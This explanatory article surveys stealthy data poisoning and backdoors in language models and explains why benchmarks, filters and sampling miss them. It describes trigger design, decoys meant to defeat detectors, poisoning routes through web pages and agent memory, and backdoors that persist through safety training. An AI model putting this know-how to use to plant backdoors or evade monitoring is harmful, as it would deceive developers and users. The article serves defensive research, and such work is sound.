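# Stealthy poisoning and why standard quality monitoring misses it

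## What stealthy poisoning is and what quality monitoring measures

Data poisoning means planting harmful content in data that a developer uses to train a machine-learning model, or that a finished system reads while it runs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known cases, both in computer security, to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Those attacks made the whole system perform worse, whereas stealthy poisoning does not affect normal performance and adds a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

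Poisoning the training data often creates a *backdoor*, a learned rule that switches on a chosen behaviour (the *payload*) only when the input contains a *trigger*. The trigger is some feature of the input, such as a string of words, a topic, a writing style or a situation. Backdoor poisoning goes back to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues taught image classifiers to mislabel any picture that contained a small patch.

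A trigger has to be something people won't run into in everyday use. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes two kinds. A trigger may be rare in normal operation, or it may be an ordinary thing that appears only when the attacker wants it to. IARPA's example of the second kind is a military patch, which could make a classifier mistake a soldier for a civilian.

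### The "Quartz ledger" model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a harmless backdoor that shows all the parts of such an attack. Khilar took a small open language model with about 360 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the narrow task of naming capital cities. Users in this task often suggest an answer. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model learns to answer Lima anyway.

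In 12.5% of the training examples, the question opens with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested, right or wrong. The *poisoning rate* is the share of a dataset, corpus or memory store that is poisoned, here 12.5%. After training, the model still corrects the user who suggests Quito, but it agrees that the answer is Quito when the same question opens with "Quartz ledger:".

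*Clean accuracy* is the score on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. Khilar's models score about 0.88 on 96 such prompts. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the payload appears. For these models it is close to 1.00, also on 96 prompts. Anyone who looks only at clean accuracy sees a model that performs about as well as it would have without the poison.

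Training leaves the ordinary answers alone because the trigger phrase tells the two kinds of example apart, so they never contradict each other. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error across all the examples, and a model with enough capacity can fit both kinds. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses this as a training objective with two parts, one that preserves clean behaviour and one that enforces the payload on triggered inputs. Preserving ordinary performance is part of the attacker's goal, because an owner would notice a backdoor that wrecked it.

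Khilar also trained the model on five decoys, which are openings such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" paired with honest answers. The decoys were meant to hinder a detector that reads the model's weights, since detecting that *some* prefix is special would no longer be enough. They presumably also narrow the rule the model learns, because a model that agreed with the user after every odd opening would get the decoys wrong.

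*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor by itself but can produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples in the same task and format. The paper's explanation, worked out in a toy model, is that many features could account for the strange answers in the poisoned examples, and the clean examples rule out all but the trigger. Adding plenty of clean data therefore may not remove the poison's effect, and inspecting training examples one at a time may not show what a model learns from the whole set.

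Guessing the phrase is not realistic either. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are around 6 × 10^18 candidates of that length alone.

### Poisoning that shows in the scores

NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect a small set of inputs. Standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning because it worsens them so much.

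The trigger for poisoned behavior can also be a topic instead of a special phrase. NIST describes subpopulation poisoning, which changes a model's answers for a group of similar inputs. In a language model, the group might be every question about one company, so users can set off the payload without typing anything unusual. Overall accuracy can fall by at most that topic's share of the test questions, which is tiny for most topics.

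Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared crude and conditional poisoning in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained three simple kinds of classifier and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. In the label-flipping runs, the poisoned images got random wrong labels. In the backdoor runs, the trigger was a small white square in the corner, and the payload was a fixed label, class 0. The table gives their results at 20% poisoning, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

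| Data and model | Accuracy lost to label flipping | Accuracy lost to backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.25 | 0.988 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 4.95 | 1.15 | 0.996 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.987 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 6.00 | 3.30 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.000 |

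With 2,000 test images, a different sample of images would change a score by most of a point, and most of the drops in score from the backdoor are about that size or smaller. In two of the 5% runs on MNIST, the backdoored model scored very slightly higher than the clean one. Attack success was at least 0.9667 in every run.

Two results complicate this contrast. The backdoor lowered the linear SVM's score on Fashion-MNIST by 3.3 points, which a careful owner might well notice. The random forest's score barely changed under label flipping, even with a fifth of the labels wrong, so a steady score does not rule out crude poisoning either. These experiments used small classical models, a visible trigger and a single random seed, so they illustrate the pattern but give little indication of how large it would be in a language model.

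Every loss in the table is measured against a *matched clean model*, which is trained in the same way but without the poison. Researchers who plant the poison themselves can always train one, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't, and has to judge its accuracy without knowing how accurate it would have been without any poison.

### Where the poison enters

Poison can enter a system built on a language model at four main places. They differ in who can write to them and whether doing so changes the model's weights.

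Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is the most exposed to poisoning. Much of its text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has a chance of contributing to it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats this open access as the main reason for concern, since an arbitrary web user lacks the access needed to poison later stages.

Fine-tuning data also changes the weights, but the sets are smaller and fewer people can write to them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes the attacker at this stage as someone who can supply fine-tuning examples, model updates or adapters (small add-on sets of weights).

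Many systems search a collection of documents, called a retrieval corpus, for passages relevant to the user's question and place the best matches in the model's input. A poisoned passage can then steer the answer without changing the model's weights. Such a passage can come from anyone able to get a document into the corpus, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the possible carriers.

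Agent memory is the newest of the four. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, and its memory is a store of notes that it keeps between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the memory after session t as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the record of the session and U is the procedure that writes the notes. Before a session starts, the system retrieves c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), the notes relevant to the user's request x_t. So if the agent reads an attacker's text once, on a web page in session 3 for example, the system can retrieve it in session 40 with no further effort from the attacker.

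Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways that notes get written:

- an explicit instruction to remember something
- a standing policy in the agent's instructions, for example to save anything useful
- automatic summaries, when a session ends or grows too long
- the agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure

In all four, the content can originate outside, and the agent later treats it as trusted knowledge.

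Sources disagree somewhat about how hard the last two places are to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* groups memory and retrieval stores with the stages that ordinary web users cannot touch. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the memory and only controls something the agent reads. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers the whole range, from direct writes to the store to a web page the agent happens to visit. The difficulty probably depends on the product, since a closed collection of company manuals is hard to get into, while nearly anyone can reach the memory of an agent that browses the web.

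What needs testing depends on whether the poison changes the model's weights. If the poison is in a document or a note, the weights are unchanged and tests of the model alone cannot find it. Strictly speaking, there is no backdoor in that case, and a targeted question takes the place of the trigger. Comparing poisoning rates across the four also requires care, because one percent of a pretraining scrape is an enormous amount of text, while one percent of a memory store may be a single note.

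### What standard monitoring covers

Most quality monitoring is meant to catch accidents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitoring of live systems into six categories. Quality checks mostly belong to the functionality category, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. Security against attacks is a separate category.

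Benchmarks, which Rao and colleagues call the most widespread evaluation tool, are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark covers only its own questions, so if none of them contains the trigger, the result is clean accuracy. Developers repeat regression tests after each change to check that what used to work still does. These tests cover only inputs that somebody thought to write down.

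A 2025 accident at OpenAI shows how quality monitoring can miss a behaviour that nobody thought to test for. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and more willing to validate users' doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks before launch: test sets for maths, coding and chat, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Results on the test sets were generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. Nobody had poisoned the model, and the flattery didn't depend on a trigger, which should have made it easier to catch than behaviour that does.

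Data filters run earlier and check documents rather than the model's behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a typical sequence: blocklists of websites, rules on length, symbols and repetition, a check that the text is English, and a classifier that scores each document's quality. Developers also remove duplicates. These steps are meant to remove badly written or machine-garbled text, not false claims written fluently.

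Poisoning can even make a document more likely to pass a filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one common set of filter rules accepted the poisoned versions of documents from two published attacks more often than the clean versions. The poison had made short documents longer or replaced a brief refusal with a fluent answer.

Some filters and detectors use *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 25 tokens. Researchers use high perplexity under a fixed model to identify strange documents, and a rise in perplexity on a fixed text to identify a model that has got worse. Khilar uses it the second way,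 and the average for 17 of the backdoored models is 25.31.

After release, developers check quality by reading or scoring a sample of real answers, or by comparing two versions of a model on live users through ratings and usage patterns. The sample contains each kind of input about as often as users send it, so a trigger that is rare in normal use, as IARPA says it must be, will be about as rare in the sample.

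User complaints can cover more inputs than any other kind of monitoring, since any input from any user can lead to one. But the user has to notice that something is wrong and report it, and the report has to stand out from routine complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults from March and April 2026 in products including its coding agent. One fault, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. User reports exposed the faults, though Anthropic at first had trouble telling those reports from normal variation in feedback.

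An idle session works much like a trigger, except that nobody planted it. Users whose sessions had been idle could at least tell that the agent had become forgetful. But a user who half believes that the capital of Peru is Quito would see no reason to complain if the model agreed.

### How researchers score a detector

Poison detectors are evaluated with separate measures, including the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a small rate matters because poison is rare. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches every poisoned document but has a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 100 clean documents for each poisoned one.

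*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have a false-positive rate too high for practical use.

Some detectors try to recover the trigger itself. *Trigger inversion* means searching backwards from a model for the input that activates its backdoor. A *withheld trigger*, also called a held-out trigger, is one that the defender does not see before the scoring. Real defenders almost never see the trigger beforehand, so any detector's score on a trigger its designers already knew may be a very weak predictor of how well real defenders would do.

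## Theory: what unchanged accuracy can and cannot rule out

A test score is an average over the inputs in the test, and a rare trigger hardly moves the average. Let p be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, a the accuracy without the trigger and b the accuracy with it. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − p)a + pb,

so the backdoor lowers the score by p(a − b).

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million ordinary inputs, and the model gets 90% of untriggered questions right and every triggered question wrong. Triggered questions then lower accuracy by 0.000001 × 0.9, or 0.00009 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the score) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, which is more than 3,000 times the drop. The test has about a 1% chance of containing any triggered question, and a single one could change the score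 by only 0.01 points. Shrinking the standard error to the size of the drop would take a test of about 110 billion questions.

The defender has a better chance of catching the attack when the trigger is a topic. If one question in 1,000 is about the targeted company, a 10,000-question test contains about ten of them. The score still falls by at most 0.09 points, well within the noise, but someone who reads those ten answers together might notice the problem. This assumes that the payload is a wrong answer. If the scoring rule ignores the payload, as it would a slanted recommendation after a correct fact, then b equals a and the score doesn't change however common the trigger is.

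### Counting failures instead of averaging

A tester can also look for the payload directly. If it appears on a share q of inputs, the chance of not seeing it in n random inputs is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 answers with no sign of the payload, the tester can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million answers.

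Checking that accuracy is unchanged is useful against accidental failures, which happen at random, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who can put the trigger in every request. A model can fail on only one in a million ordinary requests and still have an attack success rate of 100%.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have left itself a way to get any application approved by slightly changing the requested amount, and random spot checks would miss it.

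### Searching for the trigger

A tester could find a trigger of one or two tokens by trying every candidate, but a four-token phrase like "Quartz ledger:" is too long to find this way. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidates at about 30,000^k for a trigger of k tokens. The table shows how long trying them all would take at 1,000 a second.

| Trigger length in tokens | Candidates | Time to try them all |
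|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 900 million | 10 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 860 years |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^17 | 26 million years |

These times are optimistic, because the tester would need to try each candidate on several prompts and recognise the payload when it appeared. Triggers such as a writing style or a situation can't be listed as strings. But testers don't have to search blindly, and some practical scanners recover triggers from some models, for instance by building them up one token at a time.

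### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 is poisoned. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, about 8%, are poisoned.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged models to be poisoned. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the poisoned share of flagged models from 8% to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. That is unlikely if both detectors look for similar oddities, because they will probably flag many of the same clean models.

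Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,200. This calculation would not hold for an attacker who can check a model against the detector before releasing it, because the 88% detection rate would no longer apply to that attacker's models.

This calculation requires a published detector's false-positive rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, complain that almost all defences have been tested only on backdoored models, so their false-positive rates aren't reported.

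### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Perhaps a much better detector is just a matter of effort. For some models, cryptographers have proved that it isn't.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two algorithms. An honest trainer runs Train, which takes data and returns a classifier. A dishonest trainer runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell whether a classifier came from Train or Backdoor appreciably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

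This definition implies unchanged accuracy, because if Backdoor returned noticeably less accurate classifiers than Train, measuring accuracy would be an efficient way to tell them apart. A backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged and still fail the definition, for example if it is obvious to anyone who inspects the model. The definition is also relative to Train, so a proof about one training algorithm doesn't necessarily apply to another.

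In the *black-box* version, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. They assume only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already needs them. The altered classifier behaves differently only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key.

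No efficient tester can therefore find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This result is much stronger than the arithmetic of rare triggers, because it holds however cleverly the tester chooses inputs. But the signature check is part of the model, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender who can inspect the weights would easily discover it.

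In the *white-box* version, the defender sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The proofs for this version cover only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. The honest algorithm fills that layer with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

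For networks with cosine units, known as random Fourier features, telling the doctored numbers from genuine ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie post-quantum cryptography. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, it is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slight extra spread in noisy data along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

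Anyone who sees a triggered input next to the original can obtain the key to these white-box backdoors by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the trainer's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

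### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a white-box guarantee for deep networks by redefining honest training. In its setting, an honest company trains a network by any method and then *obfuscates* it, rewriting it so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data.

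The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a technique that makes it infeasible to tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with identical behaviour. Roughly speaking, reading the weights of a network obfuscated this way helps a defender little more than querying it, so the black-box guarantee extends to defenders with white-box access. A version for language models also assumes that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

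Such a backdoor seems unlikely to appear soon. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The theorem also doesn't cover a buyer who refuses obfuscated networks, because the proof compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the sparse PCA argument to pre-trained image classifiers, but they prove undetectability relative to a copy of the classifier with added noise. Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't naturally produce this noisy copy, though they conjecture, but don't prove, that their own backdoor is undetectable. Clean accuracy in Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues' work also falls by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and an owner with a matched clean model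 might notice a loss of 8.5 points without any special detector.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee so far, which holds even against defenders with unlimited computing power. They show that the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can do much better than guessing at telling them apart. If the first layer compresses n input numbers to m, a test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and accuracy can fall by no more than that amount.

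The theorem requires a first layer of random numbers that training never adjusts. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Ordinary language models train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets the key holder make two quite different inputs produce almost the same output. This could help something get past a face matcher, for example, but it is very different from a phrase that makes a chatbot misbehave.

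### What changes when the attacker controls only data

The table lists what the attacker needs in order for each of the main impossibility results to apply.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Models covered | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers in training | Two kinds of one-layer network | Weights and training data |
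| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before obfuscation | Obfuscated networks | Weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights |
| Pichler and colleagues | A share of the training data | Any model | Weights and some clean data |

A dishonest company that sells finished models has the powers in the first four rows, but someone who plants pages on the web or examples in a fine-tuning set doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could meet their white-box standard, because existing defences can detect statistical traces it leaves in a model.

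Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoners can do. A backdoor's *verifier* is the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. A poisoner teaches a model this rule through labelled examples that pair triggered inputs with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. If training succeeds, the model has learned the verifier from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. A poisoner also can't plant a verifier that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

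Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers defined on sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the secret rule depended on a single number at a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

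Three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of word choice, had results similar to those for the learnable rule. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

The theorem relies on the defender having correctly labelled triggers, but someone with thousands of them could tell that the model is poisoned without the theorem. Kaneko accepts that such examples may be hard to get, and that an attacker can make them harder to find by using sparse triggers. The theorem is about reconstructing the verifier, so it doesn't show that a defender can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. It also doesn't cover poisoners who tailor their training inputs to a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness that way.

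### No detector works against every poisoner

Pichler and colleagues study whether a defender can tell that a model is poisoned. Their attacker can only replace a share of the training examples with examples from another distribution, and an ordinary algorithm then trains the model. The defender gets the model and some extra clean data and has to say whether poisoning took place.

The proof assumes a defender who has the full training set and knows exactly what clean data looks like, which is more than any real defender would have. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than chance.

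If the number of possible examples is finite, detection can work with a large enough training set, but the size needed grows roughly with the square root of that number. Small greyscale images like those in MNIST have 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1,888, possible images. A universal detector would need a training set of more than 10^900 images. The bound assumes that clean and poisoned examples can overlap somewhat. If they never overlap, a defender who knows exactly what clean data looks like can check for examples that don't belong.

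Goldwasser and colleagues have a single construction that defeats all efficient detectors at once, whereas Pichler and colleagues show only that each detector has some poison that defeats it, and a different detector might catch that poison easily. The worst case may also involve clean data that looks nothing like real images or text. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings. They conclude that every working detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it.

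### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can wait for the trigger to arrive has an easier problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who has the model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
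2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which disagrees with f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. A higher VC dimension means a more flexible class. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning approaches 1 if and only if ε becomes much smaller than 1/VC.

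To check a suspicious input, the defender labels a small random sample of other inputs with the suspect model and trains a new function on them. The sample will probably contain no input on which the backdoor changes the output, so the new function learns the model's behaviour without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the suspicious input if most of the new functions give a different output on it from the suspect model's.

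A rare trigger therefore makes this defence easier, although it makes accuracy testing ineffective. If ε is one in a million, as in the example at the start, the defender almost always wins when the VC dimension is far below a million. But a neural network's VC dimension tends to grow with its number of weights, so a language model with billions of weights is well outside that range.

Computing time also matters. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can be efficient too. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defender only needs to check how many branches the input passes through, because a backdoor that affects few inputs has to sit deep in the tree. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

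For poisoning, the most important assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues assume this because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Real poisoners choose their triggers, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, though the strategy might still work against some of them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

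A defender could also try to make any backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues examined several ways to do this in 2022, all of which have serious limits. An owner can demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Even then, it would not protect against poisoned data, since honest training on poisoned data still produces a backdoor. Further training by the owner may not help either, because a dishonest provider can deliver a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged.

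Another method is *smoothing*, which averages the model's answers over random variations of the input. It works if the variations are larger than the attacker's change, so the defender needs to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how large the variations will be can plan the attack accordingly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, have a more promising idea. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. They start from a 1980s trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and is right for most pairs, but someone may have tampered with its answer for 30 + 45. We can find that sum indirectly by picking a random number, such as 62, and asking the program for 30 + 62, which is 92, and 45 − 62, which is 83 modulo 100.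 We then ask for 92 + 83, which gives 75. We never ask the program to add 30 and 45, so tampering with that answer has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer corrects for occasional ordinary mistakes.

Smoothing queries the model near the suspicious input, where an attacker may have corrupted every answer. The self-correction method instead queries it on inputs that each look like a random draw from ordinary data, where a model with high clean accuracy is mostly right. This is the only part of the theory where a good test score directly helps the defender. The attacker may also choose the trigger freely here, unlike in the game that Christiano and colleagues study.

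The method requires the correct answers to be related to each other in a known way, as sums are. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. They regard this as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models. For a language model, someone would first have to find a way to work out the answer to one question from the answers to several random ones, and it isn't clear that most questions people ask are related in a way that allows this.

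## Experiments on training data: pretraining scrapes and fine-tuning sets

The researchers in these experiments planted the poison themselves, so they could check how well each attack worked and, separately, whether an ordinary test would have detected it.

### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the success of a pretraining attack depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned. Researchers used to describe attacks by this percentage, the poisoning rate, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of a huge scrape is more text than most attackers could get into it.

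They pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

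The payload was gibberish, which is easy to measure. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of 50 with the trigger means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

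The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The extra clean text did not weaken the backdoor, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their percentage. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on data that included samples meant to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

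### Why filters that look for bulk miss it

Some filters check for bulk, such as a website that supplies suspiciously many pages or a passage that recurs too often. An attack that needed a fixed percentage of the corpus would have to grow with it and would stay about as visible to these filters, but one that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share as the corpus grows.

Reading a random sample also gets less useful as the corpus grows. Suppose clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, at 1,680 tokens each. The smallest model's corpus then has about 7 million documents, and someone who reads 10,000 of them has a 30% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. For the largest model, with about 155 million documents, the chance is 1.6%. To have a 95% chance there, the reader would need to sample nearly 1.9 million documents, by the rule of three.

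A filter that judges each document separately doesn't have this problem, but it has to catch nearly all the poison. One that removes 90% cuts 250 documents to 25, well below the number that worked, but an attacker who can publish 2,500 documents still gets 250 through.

False positives matter less here than elsewhere. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of clean documents would remove 1.5 million from the largest model's training set, and the developer could probably replace them with other web pages. The same error rate would be impractical if a person had to review every flagged document.

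### What ordinary tests showed

Souly and colleagues checked the clean behaviour of the 72 models only by confirming that their text stayed coherent without the trigger. They ran standard benchmarks instead on one of the poisoned Pythia models, which had trained on five fully poisoned batches (about 5,000 samples) followed by 995 clean ones.

The poisoned model scored within 0.6 points of the clean model on seven of the eight benchmarks and 1.0 point lower on the eighth, a logical reasoning test called LogiQA. But when the team reran the clean model on LogiQA, its score differed from the published figure by 1.5 points, so anyone who saw a one-point drop would reasonably attribute it to some detail of the test set-up.

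The share of untriggered continuations that stayed in English didn't change either. Only *near-trigger accuracy* did, which is the share of inputs with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It fell somewhat during poisoning, so a tester trying phrases close to the real trigger could have set off the payload by accident. But it quickly returned to nearly 100% when training continued on clean text, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. A short period of clean training can therefore leave a backdoor in place and make it harder to find by accident.

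### What later training removes

Poison in a pretraining scrape has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. In the Pythia runs, attack success fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. It fell at different rates in three models that had all started near 100%, and Souly and colleagues don't think three cases are enough to say why.

Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. The team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that discourages bad behaviour. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced attack success. In Pythia, the same kind of training reduced it almost to zero. This is encouraging for payloads that developers already train against, such as compliance with dangerous requests. It is weaker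 evidence about payloads nobody has thought of, because the corrective examples directly targeted the behaviour the backdoor changed, the choice of language.

Hubinger and colleagues had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can survive standard safety training. They fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Because these backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the experiment left open whether a stranger's web pages could implant backdoors that persist in the same way.

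### From poisoned web text to a working agent

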